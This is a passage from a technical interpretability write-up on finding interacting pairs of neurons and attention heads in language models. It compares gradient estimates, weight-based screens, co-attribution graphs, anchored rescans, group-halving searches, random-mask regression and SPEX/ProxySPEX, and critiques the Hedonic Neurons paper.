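| Task and model | Gradient only | One second-order step | Five steps |
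|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Mary and John, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Mary and John, Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Factual recall, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

In Pythia-410M, the perturbation was so large that extrapolating the curvature at the starting point made the estimate worse. On factual recall, even five steps removed little of the error. A score for pairs that uses only the curvature at the starting point will probably have similar problems.

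The curvature of a neuron's own activation function cannot replace measuring the curvature through the whole network. In three model families, the curvature through the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the activation function's and almost uncorrelated with it.

The correction cut the error by 72% to 90% for attention heads, but by only 2% to 7% for neurons perturbed after their activation function, which is the kind discussed here. Zhang and Wang take this as a sign that Y is nearly linear in such a neuron's activation. The mixed derivatives could still be large, because a product of two activations is linear in each of them.

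#### Thresholds and averages over a path

Suppose neurons i and j both have activation 1, and ablation sets them to 0. The table compares three scores with the true interaction for four later units, each of which receives both activations and outputs Y. All scores use the same sign convention as I. The path average is the average of the mixed derivative as both activations move to 0 together, with each kink treated as a very narrow bend.

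| Output of the later unit | True I | Derivative at the start | Path average | Change in slope after ablating i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the two | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Excess of the sum over 1.2 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Excess of the sum over 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Sum, capped at 0.8 | +0.8 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |

The derivative at the start detects the product but none of the thresholds. The last row is a saturated OR pair, in which either neuron alone can reach the cap.

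The path average detects all four if it samples enough points for some to fall inside the bend. Integrated Hessians, a method for measuring interactions between features, averages second derivatives along a similar path. Zhang and Wang calculate that its weighting gives constant curvature a coefficient of 1/4, where their correction needs 1/2, so it would give half of I for a pair with constant curvature. This makes it suitable for ranking pairs but not for estimating the size of an interaction.

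The choice of path is a larger problem. Moving all n neurons together covers every pair with n products at each point, but the average then includes states in which all the other neurons are partly removed, which does not happen in any of the four runs that define I. Giving each pair its own path avoids this but takes more compute than testing the pair directly.

The score in the final column can be computed without second derivatives, by running attribution patching twice, once in the unperturbed model and once with i ablated, and subtracting the first estimate of j's effect on the loss from the second. Each neuron i requires one forward and one backward pass, which cover every j. For neurons in the same layer, the score equals the mixed derivative averaged over the whole of i's perturbation. If j is in a later layer, the second estimate should use j's activation from the run with i ablated,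 and the score then also includes the chain term. The score still misses cases like the last two rows, where nothing changes until j has also moved some distance.

### Weights

Comparing weights is the only way to screen pairs without running the model. If neuron i has output direction w_i and a later neuron j has input weights u_j, the dot product w_i·u_j measures how strongly i writes to the direction that j reads. A gated neuron has two sets of input weights, so each pair has two such products. In Llama-3.1-8B, one matrix multiplication per set computes the products for all 206 million neuron pairs between two layers.

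A large product suggests a chain term between i and j. The products can also suggest pairs within a layer. If i and j both have large products with a later neuron k, then k may combine them nonlinearly, especially if one feeds k's gate and the other feeds k's second input. But the products cover only direct connections at a single token position, and leave out attention, normalisation and any path through an intermediate neuron.

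They also contain many connections that never matter. A model represents many more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so unrelated features have to share directions, and some dot products are large by accident, which is called interference. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, from the Transformer Circuits Thread, studies interference in a one-layer transformer without normalisation. It replaces the MLP with transcoder features and multiplies out the direct connections between tokens, positions, features and output logits, which turns 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million "virtual weights".

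For the token "IN", a direct weight's size was only weakly related to whether it helped the model. The largest direct weight from "IN" to an output supports "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. Its average effect on the output was about a thousandth of that of the most influential weights from "IN". Over the whole model, removing the 70% of weights with the least effect raised the training loss by only 0.01 nats.

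Large weights are sometimes informative. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights predicted Chinese characters. The study also covered features, not neurons. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so their weights are probably harder to interpret.

Most of the interference should disappear if we multiply each weight by quantities from real prompts. For a later neuron j, the product

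Δa_i × (w_i·u_j) × (slope of j's activation function) × ∂Y/∂a_j

estimates the chain term through the direct connection, as long as u_j includes the normalisation scale. The factors other than the weight come from the runs that attribution patching already needs. A connection whose source never changes, or whose target never affects Y, gets a score near zero however large its weight is.

### Co-activation and co-attribution

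Recorded activations are enough to rule out same-layer pairs in which at least one neuron already has its replacement value on every prompt of interest. They aren't enough to rule out pairs in different layers, because a backup neuron may be inactive until the other neuron's activation is replaced.

Co-activation was surprisingly good at finding pairs in one test. Gong and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's heads by how closely the size of their output followed that of the three name-writing heads across prompts. Without any ablation, this ranked a randomly chosen known backup above a randomly chosen other head 93% of the time. But all eight backups and the three name-writing heads are in layers 9 to 11. Among only the heads in those layers, the figure fell to 78%, so much of the success came from finding the right depth.

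Co-attribution measures how often two neurons *matter* on the same prompts. Shilov and colleagues used it to find the "an" community and thousands of others in Llama-3.1-8B. For each of ten million prompts, they multiplied every neuron's activation at the last token by the gradient of the log-probability of the model's top prediction, took the absolute value, and kept the top five neurons in each layer. Then they counted how often each pair appeared together.

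Raw counts favour neurons that are often important for any reason, so they converted each count into a z-score, which measures how many standard deviations the count is above what would be expected if the two neurons appeared independently. In the simplest version, if the neurons appear on fractions p_i and p_j of N prompts, the expected count is N p_i p_j and the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the expected count. For example, two neurons that each appear on 1% of ten million prompts should appear together on about 1,000 of them, and a z-score of 8 corresponds to about 1,250 prompts.

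Shilov and colleagues kept a pair if its count was at least 5 and its z-score at least 8. The minimum count matters for rare neurons. If two neurons each appear on only 1,000 of the ten million prompts, their expected count is 0.1, so two coincidences give a z-score of about 6 and five give about 15. The chance of five or more is about 1 in 13 million, but the graph covers 30 layers and so about 92 billion possible pairs. If all of them were this rare and independent, about 7,000 would still pass by chance.

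They then divided the graph into communities at six levels of detail and removed 17 neurons that were among the most important on more than 20% of prompts. Once the graph is built, an experimenter studying a particular behaviour can use it with little extra work, by looking up the neurons already known to matter and adding their strongest neighbours to the shortlist.

This method can find neurons that a ranking by single losses would miss, such as the six in the "an" community. One likely reason is that it keeps the top five neurons in every layer, whatever their absolute scores. A partly redundant neuron has a small gradient, but it can still be in the top five if most other neurons in its layer score lower. A completely dormant backup neuron has a gradient of zero, so the method would still miss it.

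The z-score is useful only for choosing which pairs to test. Two neurons that both support the same prediction will have a high z-score whether or not their effects add, so a link in the graph is not evidence of an interaction.

### Anchored rescans

An anchored rescan measures interactions directly, but only for one chosen neuron, the anchor. The rescan keeps the anchor ablated while ablating each of the other neurons in turn. The difference between a neuron's loss with the anchor ablated and its ordinary single loss is exactly I(anchor, neuron). For a set of n neurons, each anchor requires n − 1 runs beyond the single-neuron scan, and the rescan finds all the anchor's partners in that set, including dormant backups.

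Gong and colleagues use a group as the anchor. Conditional co-ablation, their rescan of GPT-2 small, keeps all three name-writing heads ablated while retesting the other 141. These are the average drops in the logit difference:

| Heads ablated | Sum of single losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| Three name-writing heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

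Neither group looks interesting alone. The interaction between the two groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72, more than either joint loss.

With a group as the anchor, the change in a head's effect combines its pairwise interactions with each member and all the higher-order interactions. Using a group also takes fewer runs than testing the members separately. Excluding the unperturbed run, the rescan took 283 runs and ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time. Testing each head with each of the three anchors separately took 567 runs and reached 93%. Four of the top eight heads in the rescan were known backups, as were about six of the top 20, so a short round of direct tests would have found most of the known backups.

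The result depends on choosing the right anchor. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that did about as much damage as the three name-writing heads, at a similar depth, and used the 16 best matches as anchors. The ranking then found the backups slightly less often than chance, so the rescan was not just picking up a general increase in sensitivity. Using only one of the name-writing heads worked as well as using all three, but adding four irrelevant heads to the group lowered the success rate from 94% to 74%. A single head or a small, well-understood group is therefore a safer anchor than a large group.

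Their score can miss interactions because it compares only the *size* of a head's effect before and after ablating the anchor. They designed it this way to find components that become more important. If ablating the anchor changes a neuron's effect from −0.4 to +0.4, the size stays the same and the score is zero, although I is +0.8. Ranking by I itself is better for finding interactions of all kinds.

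With gradients, the second scan can take much less compute. Applying attribution patching before and after ablating the anchor, then ranking heads by the difference, reached 91%. The same method with GradDrop reached 94%, as good as the real ablations. This would be very useful for neurons, since one backward pass covers all of them. But it would miss a pair like the capped sum above, and nobody seems to have tested it on neurons whose backups are known.

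The evidence outside this task is weaker. Twelve tests in GPT-2 small, using four sets of anchor heads, compared the rescan's ranking with a separate measure of how much each head compensated for the ablation. The correlation was positive in eleven tests but averaged only 0.12. For MLP neurons, Gong and colleagues report only a check that the method runs on 96 large groups.

### Spending 1,000 runs per prompt

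Suppose we can afford 1,000 runs for each prompt. Here are two simple ways to spend them:

| | All pairs among 44 neurons | 200 neurons with four anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed run | 1 | 1 |
| Single ablations | 44 | 200 |
| Pairs | 946 | 790 |
| Total | 991 | 991 |
| Share of the shortlist's pairs tested | 100% | 4% |

(Each of the four anchors has 199 partners, but the six pairs of anchors would otherwise count twice.)

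The first plan finds any interaction among the top 44 neurons, but no others. If the top neuron has a backup that ranks 120th by single loss, only the second plan can find it. But the second plan will miss an interaction between the neurons ranked 30th and 35th unless one of them is an anchor. The second plan is better for finding backups, and the first for studying a behaviour when we already have a short list of neurons.

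In most cases, a mixture is better than either. The following plan also uses 1,000 runs, if a backward pass counts as two:

1. **Choose 200 neurons.** Take 120 with the largest estimated single effects, 40 neighbours of those from a co-attribution graph or from the weights, and 40 at random from the same layers.
2. **Scan them (603 runs).** Run the model unperturbed and with each neuron ablated, and follow each of these 201 runs with a backward pass. This gives all the single losses and a gradient-based estimate of I for all 19,900 pairs.
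3. **Rescan under one anchor (199 runs).** A neuron with a large single effect is a good default. A large gap between noising and denoising is another reason to choose a neuron.
4. **Test the 98 remaining pairs with the highest scores (98 runs).** Each pair has two gradient estimates, one with i ablated and one with j ablated. Include some pairs for which the two disagree, since that often means a threshold.
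5. **Test 100 random pairs from those left over (100 runs).**

We need the last step to tell how much the screen missed. After steps 3 and 4, 19,603 pairs remain untested. Suppose the screen found 40 pairs with an interaction above 0.2 logits in either direction, and 2 of the 100 random pairs also pass that threshold. The best estimate is then that 2% of the untested pairs do, or about 390. The screen would have found only 40 of about 430 such pairs, or 9%.

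The estimate is rough. With 2 successes in 100, a 95% interval for the true share runs from about 0.2% to 7%, or about 50 to 1,400 missed pairs. The screen therefore found between 3% and 45% of the pairs that would pass the threshold. Even if none of the 100 random pairs had passed, up to about 3% of the untested pairs, or nearly 600, still could.

Testing more prompts lowers the upper limit. If we draw a new set of 100 random pairs on each of 50 prompts and none of the 5,000 shows a large interaction, the limit drops to about 0.06%, or 12 missed pairs per prompt. This assumes that the results are independent, which is optimistic when prompts share a template. The limit also applies to the average over pairs and prompts, so the test could still miss a pair that interacts strongly on one unusual prompt.

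Unlike the AtP\* bound, this estimate doesn't assume that effects add, because it is based on measured interactions. But the pairs must be drawn at random, since swapping an unpromising pair for a more promising one would bias the estimate. We can sample pairs more heavily if they seem more likely to interact, as long as we weight each result by the inverse of the pair's chance of selection. For example, a pair with a 1 in 10 chance of being drawn counts as 10 pairs.

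The random pairs don't directly measure interactions involving neurons outside the shortlist of 200, so 40 of the 200 are also chosen at random. About 36 of the 100 random pairs will include at least one of these 40. If those pairs interact about as often as the other random pairs, the scores used to choose the other 160 neurons did little to select neurons that interact more often, and many more interactions probably lie outside the shortlist.

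## Testing many neurons at once

Before searching a group of neurons for interacting pairs, it is worth checking whether any of them interact. MacLeod and colleagues suggest ablating the whole group and comparing the resulting loss with the sum of the losses from ablating each neuron alone. If we already have the single-neuron losses, this takes one more run per prompt, while testing every pair among 100 neurons takes 4,950. If the two numbers differ, at least some of the neurons interact. If they match, there may be no interactions, or several that cancel out.

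### How a group's loss breaks down

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the loss from ablating any set C of components is

D(C) = sum of D(i) + sum of I(i,j) + sum of I(i,j,k) + …

where the sums cover every single component in C, every pair, every triple and so on, up to the whole set. The proof is pure algebra, so it holds for neurons too, as long as each neuron gets the same replacement value in every run. The term for a triple is whatever its single losses and pairwise interactions leave unexplained:

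I(i,j,k) = D(i,j,k) − D(i,j) − D(i,k) − D(j,k) + D(i) + D(j) + D(k)

Eight neurons have 8 single losses, 28 pairwise interactions and 219 higher-order terms. Measuring all of them takes 256 runs, and each extra neuron doubles that number. Shilov and colleagues could run every combination for the "an" community because it has only six neurons.

The group check measures the sum of all the interaction terms, so it can easily miss interactions that cancel. Suppose a group consists of an OR pair and an AND pair whose outputs add. Ablating each neuron alone gives losses of 0, 0, 1 and 1, and ablating all four together gives a loss of 2. The group looks additive, although the OR pair has I = +1 and the AND pair has I = −1.

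The loss from ablating a group can even shrink as the group grows. As we saw on the Mary-and-John task, ablating all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small causes a smaller loss (3.68 logits) than ablating only the 26 in the known circuit (4.75 logits). Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same order on 860 of their 1,000 prompt pairs, so the result is not an artefact of averaging.

The result also complicates the common practice of evaluating a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring the drop in performance. Here the drop is 1.44, but the same ablation improves the score once the circuit is gone, so the drop can't simply be read as the part of the behaviour that the circuit leaves out. The interaction of −2.52 between the circuit and the other heads is the sum of every interaction term that includes at least one head from each side. These terms include 3,068 pairs, as well as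 triples and larger groups.

### Finding a pair by halving

When the group check finds an interaction, we can look for its source by splitting the group in half. Suppose only neurons 3 and 6 in a group of eight interact, with I = +0.8. Testing every pair takes 37 runs: one unperturbed, eight with single neurons and 28 with pairs. Halving starts with the same first nine runs. In this example, the single losses for neurons 1 to 8 are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2. Each later run ablates a group, and the group's excess is its loss minus the sum of its neurons' single losses.

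| Run | Neurons ablated | Sum of single losses | Group loss | Excess | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1–8 | 2.0 | 2.8 | +0.8 | The group contains an interaction |
| 11 | 1–4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | The pair is not within 1–4 |
| 12 | 5–8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | Each half contains one of the pair |
| 13 | 1, 2 and 5–8 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 | The one in 1–4 is 3 or 4 |
| 14 | 3 and 5–8 | 1.2 | 2.0 | +0.8 | It is 3 |
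| 15 | 3, 5 and 6 | 0.5 | 1.3 | +0.8 | Its partner is 5 or 6 |
| 16 | 3 and 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | Its partner is 6 |

This takes 16 runs instead of 37. The saving grows quickly with the number of neurons. If only one pair among 1,024 neurons interacts, the same procedure finds it with at most 21 group runs, while an exhaustive test has to cover 523,776 pairs. Nearly all of the procedure's runs are then single-neuron runs.

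The procedure relies on there being exactly one interaction, and it fails in different ways when that is false.

Interactions with opposite signs can cancel. If neurons 1 and 2 also interact, with I = −0.8, the excess in run 10 is zero and the search stops without finding either pair. Testing random groups is a good safeguard. If each neuron has a 50% chance of being in a group, the group contains exactly one of these two pairs 3/8 of the time. The chance that none of ten random groups does so is about 1%.

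*Triples.* A three-way interaction can lead the search to the wrong pair, so it is worth always ending with a run that ablates only the pair it found. Suppose no pair interacts, but neurons 2, 3 and 6 back one another up, so that the extra 0.8 appears only when all three are ablated. Run 10 again gives an excess of 0.8, and runs 11 and 12 give none. Run 13 leaves out neuron 3, so its excess is zero, which points to neuron 3 or 4. The next run leaves out neuron 2, so its excess is also zero, which seems to rule out neuron 3. By run 16 the search has settled on neurons 4 and 8, neither of which is part of the interaction. Ablating just those two gives no excess, which exposes the mistake.

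Many weak interactions can add up to about the same excess as one strong pair. If all 28 pairs had an interaction of +0.03, the excess for the whole group would be 0.84. Each half would have an excess of 0.18, so the excess would fade gradually as the groups shrank. The excess from one strong pair stays at full size if both neurons are in the same half and disappears if they are separated.

*Noise.* If each run has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the error in a pairwise interaction is 2σ, but the error in the excess of eight neurons is about 7.6σ. Most of this comes from the unperturbed run, which is counted seven times in the calculation. Averaging many repeats of that run, with different batch sizes, reduces the error to about 3σ.

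### Random masks

In halving, the choice of each group depends on the previous result. We can instead choose all the groups at random in advance, run them in any order, and work out the interactions afterwards. A mask is a list of the neurons to perturb in one run.

It helps to write x_i = 1 when neuron i is intact and x_i = −1 when it is perturbed. Any output measure then has the form

Y = c₀ + sum of c_i x_i + sum of c_ij x_i x_j + …

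with further terms for triples and larger sets. An OR gate, for example, is ¾ + ¼x₁ + ¼x₂ − ¼x₁x₂. If each neuron is perturbed half the time, independently of the others, then multiplying Y by x_i x_j and averaging over many masks gives c_ij, because every other term averages to zero. The interaction between i and j, averaged over all states of the other neurons, is −4c_ij. For the OR gate this is +1, as it should be.

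Every run provides information about every pair, but it is noisy because all the other neurons are changing too. Suppose Y has a standard deviation of 1 logit across masks. After 2,000 runs, the standard error of c_ij is about 0.022. A pair with an average interaction of 0.4 has a coefficient of magnitude 0.1. This is about 4.5 standard errors, just enough to pass the Bonferroni threshold for the 4,950 pairs among 100 neurons. Testing those pairs directly takes 5,051 runs. Fitting the single effects first and subtracting them reduces the noise and the number of runs needed.

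Regression estimates all the terms together. With 100 neurons, a model with single and pairwise terms has 5,051 unknowns, so ordinary least squares needs at least 5,051 runs and saves no runs over testing each term separately. The LASSO, a form of sparse regression, can use fewer runs. It adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which sets most of them to exactly zero. This works well if most of the true coefficients are close to zero. However, the computation still has to list every pair of neurons, and one MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B has about 103 million pairs.

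It is difficult to choose what share of neurons to perturb in each run. Perturbing half of them gives the most balanced data, since each pair is perturbed together in a quarter of the runs, but a model missing half of its important neurons may barely work. Perturbing 5% keeps the model much closer to normal, but each pair is then perturbed together in only 1 run in 400, or about ten times in 4,000 runs.

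### SPEX and ProxySPEX

Researchers at Berkeley developed two methods for finding interactions without listing every pair. They designed the methods mainly to find which words in a prompt interact, but the methods require only a list of things to switch on and off, so they could also work for neurons.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, assume that only a few coefficients are large (sparsity) and that each of these involves only a few units (low degree). Their method chooses masks that sort the coefficients into bins:

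1. Give each unit a random string of eight bits, and use the strings to construct 256 masks.
2. Convert the 256 outputs into 256 totals. Each total is the sum of the coefficients that fall into one bin, and a coefficient's bin depends on the strings of its units. If few coefficients are large, most bins contain at most one of them.
3. Repeat the runs with the state of certain units reversed throughout. A coefficient changes sign if this reverses an odd number of its units. The pattern of sign changes over many such repeats shows which units the coefficient belongs to. An error-correcting code, of the kind used for sending messages over noisy channels, makes this work even when some of the signs are wrong.
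4. Do all this with three different sets of strings. A coefficient identified in one set helps to separate it from others that share its bin in another.

SPEX needs about 3 × 256 × 5 × log n runs for n units, where the 5 is roughly the largest number of units in an interaction. For 1,000 units, this is about 27,000 or 38,000 runs, depending on the base of the logarithm, compared with 500,501 for testing every pair. For 100 units, it is around 20,000 runs, about four times as many as testing every pair. SPEX therefore needs fewer runs than pairwise testing only above about 200 to 250 units, although it also finds interactions among more than two units.

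In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) add a third assumption, hierarchy: if a set of units has a large coefficient, its smaller subsets usually do too. To check this on a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, they listed the sets with the largest coefficients. On average, more than 80% of the subsets made by removing one unit from a listed set were also on the list.

ProxySPEX runs the model with random masks and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the output. These are small decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before. A known algorithm converts the trees exactly into coefficients, and ProxySPEX keeps only the largest, about 200 of which were enough to match the full set. ProxySPEX reached the same accuracy as SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. The experiments used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n masks, which is about 1,300 to 5,300 for n =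 100 units. At the upper end of that range, ProxySPEX still takes as many runs as testing every pair.

Trees make one split at a time, so they can overlook a pair that has only a joint effect, such as Y = x_i x_j. Butler and colleagues found in simulations that the trees do worse when interactions are sparse but not hierarchical. Backup pairs, which act like an OR gate, should be less of a problem. Random masks often ablate one neuron when the other is already ablated, so each neuron has a single coefficient of ¼.

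*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why it is useful to follow up with a direct test. GPT-4o mini answered an easy version of the trolley problem correctly only 8% of the time. Single-word scores pointed to "trolley", but replacing it with synonyms made little difference. SPEX identified a combination of four words: two occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". When the researchers replaced all four, the model almost never failed.

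#### Attention heads in Llama

The only results on model components are for attention heads. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions about US history, in three groups of three layers. They set random subsets of heads to zero and used the model's accuracy as Y. The sum of the squared coefficients (the "spectral energy") divides up as follows:

| Layers | Single heads | Interactions within a layer | Interactions across layers |
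|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 14–16 | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| 30–32 | 51% | 39% | 10% |

In the last three layers, about four fifths of the interaction energy is within a layer, although only about a third of the possible pairs are within a layer. Using the interactions to choose which heads to remove preserved more of the model's accuracy than using LASSO scores for single heads or the best of 5,000 random choices.

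Interactions within a layer grow surprisingly large towards the end of the model, where fewer components remain to combine the heads' outputs. This may be because the analysis uses accuracy, which can make additive effects on the logits look like an interaction. Late heads may have larger or more direct effects on the logits, which would make this distortion worse. Repeating the analysis with logit differences would show whether this explanation is right. The percentages also average over states with many heads missing, so they don't measure how the heads interact in the intact model.

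### What an averaged interaction measures

So far, I(i,j) has meant the interaction with every other neuron intact. Tests with random masks measure something different, as do the interaction indices that many attribution tools report. The best known of these indices is the Shapley interaction index, which comes from the branch of game theory about dividing a group's earnings among its members.

All of these can be written as averages of I(i,j) over different states of the other neurons, though the usual definitions reverse the sign. The Banzhaf interaction index gives every combination of the other neurons the same weight, so it equals −4c_ij in our sign convention. (The conversion table in ProxySPEX multiplies by −2 for sets of every size, which is right only for single units.) Most combinations have about half of the other neurons missing, so these states dominate the average. The Shapley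 index gives equal weight to each *number* of missing neurons. With six neurons, the states with zero, one, two, three and four of the other neurons missing each get a fifth of the total weight.

The choice can decide whether an interaction appears at all. Consider two groups of six neurons. In one, any single neuron is enough to produce an output of 1. In the other, all six are necessary. Every pair within a group gives the same result:

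| Measure | Any one is enough | All six are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| I, all others intact | 0 | −1 |
| Shapley interaction | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Banzhaf interaction | +0.06 | −0.06 |

If any one of the six neurons is enough, a pair interacts only when the other four have been removed. An ordinary pairwise test misses this interaction because it leaves those four intact, but both averages include it. If all six are necessary, the pair interacts only while the other four are intact, so averaging reduces a complete dependence to −0.2 or −0.06, depending on which average is used.

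In principle, we could use the random-mask coefficients to calculate the interaction in the intact model:

I(i,j) = −4 × (c_ij + sum of c_ijk + …)

where the sum includes every larger set that contains both i and j. But this adds up many small coefficients, including those that a sparse method has set to zero, to predict a state that the masks almost never visit. With 100 neurons and a 50% chance of perturbing each, a mask that perturbs fewer than 20 is already extremely rare. If the question is what happens when two neurons are removed from a working model, it is better to use the averages only to find candidates, then run the ordinary four-run test. For finding hidden backups, the averages are useful in their own right.

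### Coalitions of neurons

*Hedonic Neurons* (Chowdhury, Nijasure et al., 2025) divides whole MLP layers into groups of neurons that supposedly work together. It analyses layers 7 to 14 of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, each fine-tuned to score how well a document matches a search query. It is one of the few studies of interactions between individual neurons, but its main score has a serious problem.

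The method starts by scoring every pair in a layer in one of two ways. *Orthogonal co-activation* is

(1 − |cosine between the two output directions|) × correlation between the two activations

so a pair scores highly if its neurons are active together but write in different directions. This could be a reasonable screening score, but it doesn't measure an interaction, because two such neurons can have perfectly additive effects. *Pairwise ablation synergy* has the same formula as I. The ablation resets a neuron to its weights from before fine-tuning, and a second derivative stands in for the actual ablations to save compute.

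Next, an algorithm from the theory of coalition formation divides the neurons into coalitions. A group's value for a neuron is that neuron's average score with its three best partners in the group. The algorithm samples 800,000 small groups, finds the one with the highest value for each neuron, and draws arrows from the neuron to its three best partners there. A set of neurons whose arrows all point to neurons in the set becomes a coalition. The algorithm removes that coalition and repeats this until no neurons are left. With high probability, few of the sampled groups have a higher value for every member than the coalition that member ended up in.

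#### What the synergy score measures

The problem is the output that the synergy score uses. Chowdhury and colleagues take the residual stream immediately after the MLP block and apply the model's final scoring weights directly:

Y = r·(z₀ + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …) + b

Here r contains the scoring weights, z₀ is the stream before the block adds anything, and b is a constant. The expression is linear and leaves out the later parts of the model, the only place where neurons in the same layer can interact. Both the score and its second-derivative version should therefore be zero for every pair.

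Yet the paper reports average pairwise synergies of 0.09 to 0.16 for its coalitions, so the actual calculation must differ from the description. The code might apply the model's final normalisation before the scoring weights, so that the score would measure interactions through normalisation. Or it might ablate the same neuron number in all eight fine-tuned layers at once, so that the later layers could create interactions. The paper doesn't include enough detail to determine what was calculated, so we can't interpret the reported synergies.

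The sign of the synergy is also uncertain, because the appendix formula that evaluates the coalitions has the opposite sign to the formula that builds them and to its own description in words. The appendix also reports the total synergy in a coalition divided by the sum of its single effects. For groups made by k-means clustering, the average pairwise synergy is negative (−0.23 in one case) while this ratio is positive (0.32). That can happen if many single effects are negative, but the paper doesn't discuss it.

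The headline improvement in pairwise synergy, +0.29, is over k-means, although the paper's conclusion describes it as over the strongest baseline. Random groups score about zero, which is better than k-means, and the improvement over them is about 0.13. Some improvement is also guaranteed because the algorithm selects groups for high synergy and the evaluation measures synergy.

The other results don't depend on the synergy score used in the evaluation. Ablating one coalition lowered performance on new data by 0.10 to 0.17, compared with 0.02 to 0.04 for clusters. The coalitions' average activations also tracked standard search statistics, such as the share of query words found in the document, more closely (R² of 0.55 to 0.67, compared with 0.10 to 0.18 for clusters). So the method may well find useful groups, but neurons with large, purely additive effects could give the same results. Coalitions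 built from orthogonal co-activation, which contains no information about interactions, produced more than half of the performance drop in every case.

Chowdhury and colleagues also traced coalitions from one layer to the next and found that 47% to 78% vanished at each step, while almost none merged. The formula for the link between two neurons has a similar problem. It uses a single entry of the next layer's input weight matrix, but the columns of that matrix correspond to entries of the residual stream, not to neurons in the previous layer. The dot product from the previous section would measure the connection.

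### How sparse are interactions?

All the methods that reduce the number of runs assume that most interactions are negligible. There is fairly good evidence for this assumption for words in a prompt, since a few hundred coefficients can predict the output for inputs of several hundred words. There is very little evidence for or against it for neurons.

Even when a behaviour depends on few neurons, as Arora and colleagues found for subject–verb agreement, every pair of those neurons could still interact.

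Many small interactions can add up to a large one. If only pairs contributed, the interaction of −2.52 between GPT-2's name circuit and its other heads would average −0.0008 for each of the 3,068 pairs. If every pair were close to that average, sparse regression would probably set them all to zero, and its prediction for ablating all the heads would be off by more than two thirds of the true loss. The real interactions are surely less even, but nobody seems to have measured how uneven they are.

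In 2024, Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make interactions sparser by describing a network's activations with a new set of directions, the Local Interaction Basis, chosen so that features in neighbouring layers have as few connections as possible. It gave sparser interactions than a standard method in small networks for modular addition and image recognition, but little or no improvement in language models. This is a reason not to assume that interactions in language models are sparse, though it doesn't prove they are dense, because a different set of directions might work better. The result also concerns connections between layers, which are closer to chain terms than to curvature.

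Whether interactions are sparse also depends on which expansion we use. The loss expansion for the six neurons, any one of which is enough, has a single nonzero term, the one for all six together. The expansion used with random masks has 63 coefficients for the same group apart from the constant, each only 1/64 in size. SPEX would have trouble with this group, even though the behaviour is easy to describe. Backup groups like this are among the most interesting things to look for, and the "an" community suggests that MLP neurons do form them.

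Researchers can test the assumption on the neurons under study by fitting the sparse model to some of the masks and checking how well it predicts the results for the rest. Poor predictions mean the model has missed important terms. Good predictions support the assumption as long as the test masks resemble the ablations that matter. A model that predicts well when half of the neurons are removed could still be wrong about removing two, so some of the test masks should perturb only two or three neurons.
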